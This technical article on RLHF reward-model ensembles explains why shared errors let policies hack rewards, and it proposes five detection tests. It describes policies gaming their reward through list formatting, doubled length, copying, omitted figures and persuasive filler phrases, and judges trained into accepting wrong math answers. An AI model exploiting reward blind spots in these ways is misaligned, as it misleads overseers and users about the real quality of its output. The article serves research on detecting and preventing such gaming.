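Each ensemble had five members, either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, served as the evaluator. The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies, as picked by reward models with 3 billion parameters, got a higher score from the evaluator than an answer from the starting model.

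| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% in dialogue. Varying the pretraining seed raised the gain over a single model on summaries from 2.0 points to 4.7 with the mean.

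The minimum did worse than the mean except with the smallest models on summaries, where it was slightly ahead (72.7% against 72.1% with pretraining seeds). Eisenstein and colleagues judged it inferior overall. In dialogue, the minimum over five small models from one pretraining run did no better than a single model (72.5% against 72.7%). Choosing among 64 answers moves the policy only a little, so these results are weaker evidence about the minimum in reinforcement learning, where the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

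Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the reward models. These are the evaluator's average scores for summaries when the ensembles used the mean:

| Size of each reward model | KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
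| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score for every kind of small model. At 770 million parameters, the score fell for every kind except the ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

At 3 billion parameters, the T5 evaluator found no decline. But it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to pick the better answer. The ensembles' answers again did better than those from single models. However, some policies' win rates under PaLM 2 fell as those policies moved further from the starting model, a decline that the T5 evaluator had missed.

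### Reward hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting model and the preference data. They found five, all of which appeared even with an ensemble of five separately pretrained models:

- **Lists:** In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
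- **Length:** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Copying:** The longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with the post also doubled.
- **Brevity:** News summaries became much shorter.
- **Missing numbers:** News summaries contained fewer figures, which makes them less specific and harder to contradict.

The two changes in the Reddit summaries exaggerate a real pattern. People slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, but the preferred summaries were still far shorter than the trained policy's. Every reward model had learned that longer was better, but none had learned how long was too long. The lists are harder to explain, because list format by itself didn't separate preferred answers from rejected ones in the data, so checking the comparisons for a preference for lists would not have predicted this hack.

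The researchers' explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences in training change the score. Far from the training data, the members may all extrapolate in the same way. For example, a summary twice the usual length is far from the data, but all five models give it a high score.

### Why human data gave a less hopeful result

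Ensembles did better in the simulated tests by Coste and colleagues, where the wrong labels had been flipped at random. Five reward models trained with different seeds fit such errors in somewhat different ways, so combining their scores reduces the effect of the errors.

Human labels also contain systematic patterns, such as a mild preference for longer answers. These patterns bias every reward model in the same direction, so combining the models does not remove the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models trained on the same dataset relied too heavily on features such as length, list-like structure and jargon, which were unevenly distributed there.

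Pretraining is another source of shared error. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The same developer had trained two of them, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Similar differences showed up in the underlying language models before any reward training. An ensemble built on a single language model would share that model's biases, however much the developer varied the comparisons and seeds.

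Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies roughly to convergence at each KL setting, which gave the policies more time to find errors than they would have had partway through a run. The reward models are small and old, and no people judged the final answers. But the researchers counted the doubled length and the rise in lists directly, so those results don't depend on an evaluator.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

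Afrin and Shihab describe the cost of shared errors with a formula that survey statisticians have long used. Suppose each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²)/J² = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. So the J correlated models reduce the variance as much as this number of independent ones:

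J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

| Correlation | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | – |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that number above 2. Lowering the correlation among the five models to 0.2 helps more than adding a thousand equally correlated models would.

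A test for shared errors should measure the correlation between the reward models' errors, meaning their scores minus the true quality. Two accurate reward models should have highly correlated scores, so correlated scores alone are no cause for concern.

### How much error a search can find

Best-of-n doesn't pick an average answer, so the average error understates the risk. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's average error, and suppose the ensemble scores K candidate answers to one prompt. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected error of the selected answer in four steps:

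1. The selected answer's error is at most the largest error among the K candidates.
2. For any t > 0, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, each term averages at most exp(t²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2.
4. Choosing t = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible and gives √(2v log K).

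An offset shared by every answer to the prompt adds to the overstatement but doesn't change which answer is selected. On average, the selected answer's true quality is below the best candidate's by at most twice the bound.

Suppose each of five models has an error variance of 1. With independent errors, v is 0.2, and the bound for 32 candidates is 1.18 points. With a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6 and the bound is 2.04. Infinitely many models with that correlation would only lower it to 1.86. Raising the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 multiplies each bound by √2, so the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates.

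These are upper limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. Across 120 simulated settings with normal errors, the overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality was at most 12%.

The result applies better to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. It assumes that the candidates come from a distribution on which the errors average zero once the prompt's offset is removed. Training can move the policy to answers where this is no longer true. If all the reward models overrate long summaries, a policy that learns to write long summaries raises the average error, and the square-root-of-a-logarithm bound no longer applies.

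### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own, with the parts independent. For J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the scores across the models. The shared part is absent from the second line.

If five models with Var(u) = 1 share no error, their disagreement is 0.8 and their average error has a variance of 0.2. If they also share an error with a variance of 1, the disagreement is still 0.8, but the average error has a variance of 1.2. A developer who looks only at disagreement can't tell these ensembles apart, although the variance of the average error is six times as large in the second.

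Detecting an error that all the models share takes outside information about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. More elaborate statistics on the scores aren't enough. Suppose all five models score a long answer 2 points above a short one. The long answer may really be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every model may overrate length by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell which is true. Afrin and Shihab's proof has the same form. It shows that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

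### Measurements on real reward models

In their largest audit, Afrin and Shihab used up to four reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 200 prompts. The first two are from the DeBERTa family, and the other two are from the Gemma and Mistral families. A reward model built on Llama stood in for true quality. The scores are standardized.

| Model that wrote the answers | Reward models | Effective number | Overstatement of the selected answer | Quality lost against the best candidate |
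|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 2, same family | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| SmolLM2 | 4, three families | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 2, same family | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Qwen | 4, three families | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four models were worth about one and a half independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 between their errors. Going from one model to four cut the overstatement by a third for SmolLM2 and by almost half for Qwen, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. So an ensemble can make the reported score much more accurate without choosing much better answers.

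The comparison has two weaknesses. The panels differ in which models they contain as well as how many, so part of the change may come from which models joined. Also, any error in the Llama model looks like an error that all the others share, which lowers the effective number.

The GSM8K audit described earlier avoids both problems because it checks answers against the known solutions and averages over every combination of its five judges. Using five judges instead of one reduced the overestimate of the selected answer's score by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer scores 1.

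Afrin and Shihab also offer a correction for errors in the stand-in for quality. They measure the reward models' errors against two different stand-ins and compute the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the stand-ins err independently, their own errors cancel. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy stand-in and 0.623 with two. Two language models are unlikely to err independently, so the best pairs combine different kinds of evidence, such as an exact check and a reward model.

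They also derived a guarantee for real tasks from such measurements, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

### Test 1: a judge from another model family

The easiest outside check is to score the optimized answers with a judge built on a different language model that played no part in training. If the training reward keeps rising while the judge's score stalls, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to the reward models used in training. Christian and colleagues' results give reason to expect this check to catch biases inherited from pretraining.

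Language models from different families share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

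Choosing judges from different model families did little to reduce shared errors. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9, perhaps because the strongest models fail on the same hard cases.

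Optimization makes the shared errors worse. In experiments by Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered math problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions and trained on those verdicts. An output format that left little room for reasoning kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to other judges:

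| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row is the minimum rule applied to yes-or-no verdicts, and it still let through more than half of the wrong answers. The table shows the mildest of three training runs. The strict panel accepted an average of 65% across all three after training. The Llama judge would have given some warning, because its acceptance rate rose much less than the model's own, but the Gemma judge would have given very little.

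Adding evaluators from other model families to the reward doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators from different families. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. In similar runs with a single evaluator, the model learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

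A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may matter more than its family. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against judges of various sizes and families. Judges that were better at telling the answers apart before training generally accepted fewer wrong ones by the end, though the study covers only 12 combinations of model and judge.

The judging procedure also matters. Zhou had the judge commit to its own solution before comparing it with the answer it was shown. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1.2%, because the judge then accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. The method works for problems with a definite answer, but not for essays, where there is no single answer to match.

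### Test 2: exact verifiers

For math, code and other checkable tasks, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run unit tests. This gives outside information that the reward models lack, and it doesn't share their bias toward fluent writing. In one of Wang's runs, a 500-million-parameter model was trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge. By the end, the judge accepted 91% of held-out answers, up from 57%, but the verifier showed that accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%.

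Test problems must not be used to compute the reward. Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of training prompts largely prevented the late collapse, and doing so for 10% kept accuracy stable. This is a useful defense, but those prompts can no longer serve as an independent test.

A verifier can also make mistakes. Wang checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the verifier had marked wrong, and found that the verifier had misread 5.7% of them. In one run, the model stopped writing the marker that normally precedes the final number, so the verifier used the last number in the text instead. Developers should read a sample of the verifier's rejections before treating a gap between the judge and the verifier as reward hacking.

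The tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard. Afrin and Shihab planned to use HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but their small model failed the tests for every one, so the verifier couldn't distinguish between the reward models. Checking the final answer also doesn't measure tone, honesty or whether the explanation makes sense, so a reward model could be reliable on arithmetic and still overrate flattery.

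### Test 3: people judging the optimized answers

For open-ended writing, people are the remaining outside source of judgments. They need to judge answers from the trained policy because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, a reward model has to be reliable on the kinds of outputs that optimization will lead the policy to produce.

A practical check is to save the policy at several points in training and ask people to compare its answers with those of the starting model, without telling them which is which. If the reward rises between two saved versions but the human win rate doesn't, the reward models probably share an error. Kohli's data suggests that people make more varied mistakes than language models do. Panels of ten annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine language models.

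Small samples limit what this test can detect. With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a change from 55% to 50% could easily be due to chance. If a hack appears in 1% of answers, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

Tuning an automated judge to match a small sample of human labels may not be a reliable way to extend that sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

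People can also share the reward models' errors, because the models learned from human judgments. Zhou cites earlier research in which both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred convincingly written answers to correct ones. Annotators who have time to check facts, or who see the source document, are a better test than those who repeat the quick judgments behind the training data.

### Test 4: drift in length and format

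A developer can run some checks without judging the quality of answers. One is to count features of the policy's answers throughout training, such as length, the share of answers with lists, the share of text copied from the prompt and the number of figures, and compare them with the preferred answers in the preference data. If the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to 50%, the reward is favoring something that the people who supplied the data did not obviously ask for.

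Drift toward lists is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that quality has fallen, since some prompts are better answered with a list. The developer can write the same content with and without the list, then have both the reward models and people judge the two versions. If the reward models score the list version much higher and people don't prefer it, the developer has found the shared error.

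Correcting the reward for one feature can shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the decline. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

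Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a real fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of those answers. They surveyed 30 methods for removing such biases and found that none was published with enough evidence to tell the difference. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different policies, and then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery together with correctness.

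Counting features misses errors that leave the form of an answer unchanged. In one of Wang's runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens, and the other answers averaged 183. A typical wrong answer that the judge accepted, from another run, worked through a problem correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter during training, so a check for growing length would not have detected them.

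### Test 5: variance during training

A developer can also track the variance of the ensemble members' existing scores at every training step and compare it with the variance on held-out human-written answers. A steady rise, like the one in the simulated study when the policy maximized the mean, suggests that the policy has started producing answers that some members score wrongly.

Low or steady variance is much weaker evidence, because an error that all the reward models share does not increase it. Variance is also less informative if the training objective penalizes it directly.

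Keeping one reward model out of the objective partly solves the second problem, but that model should come from a separate pretraining run. In the best-of-64 test by Eisenstein and colleagues, models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen summaries 0.53 points below the model used to choose them, while models from the same run scored them only 0.25 below. A held-out model that shared its pretraining with the others would therefore have revealed less than half as much of the overstatement as a separately pretrained one, and neither would have penalized the doubled length.
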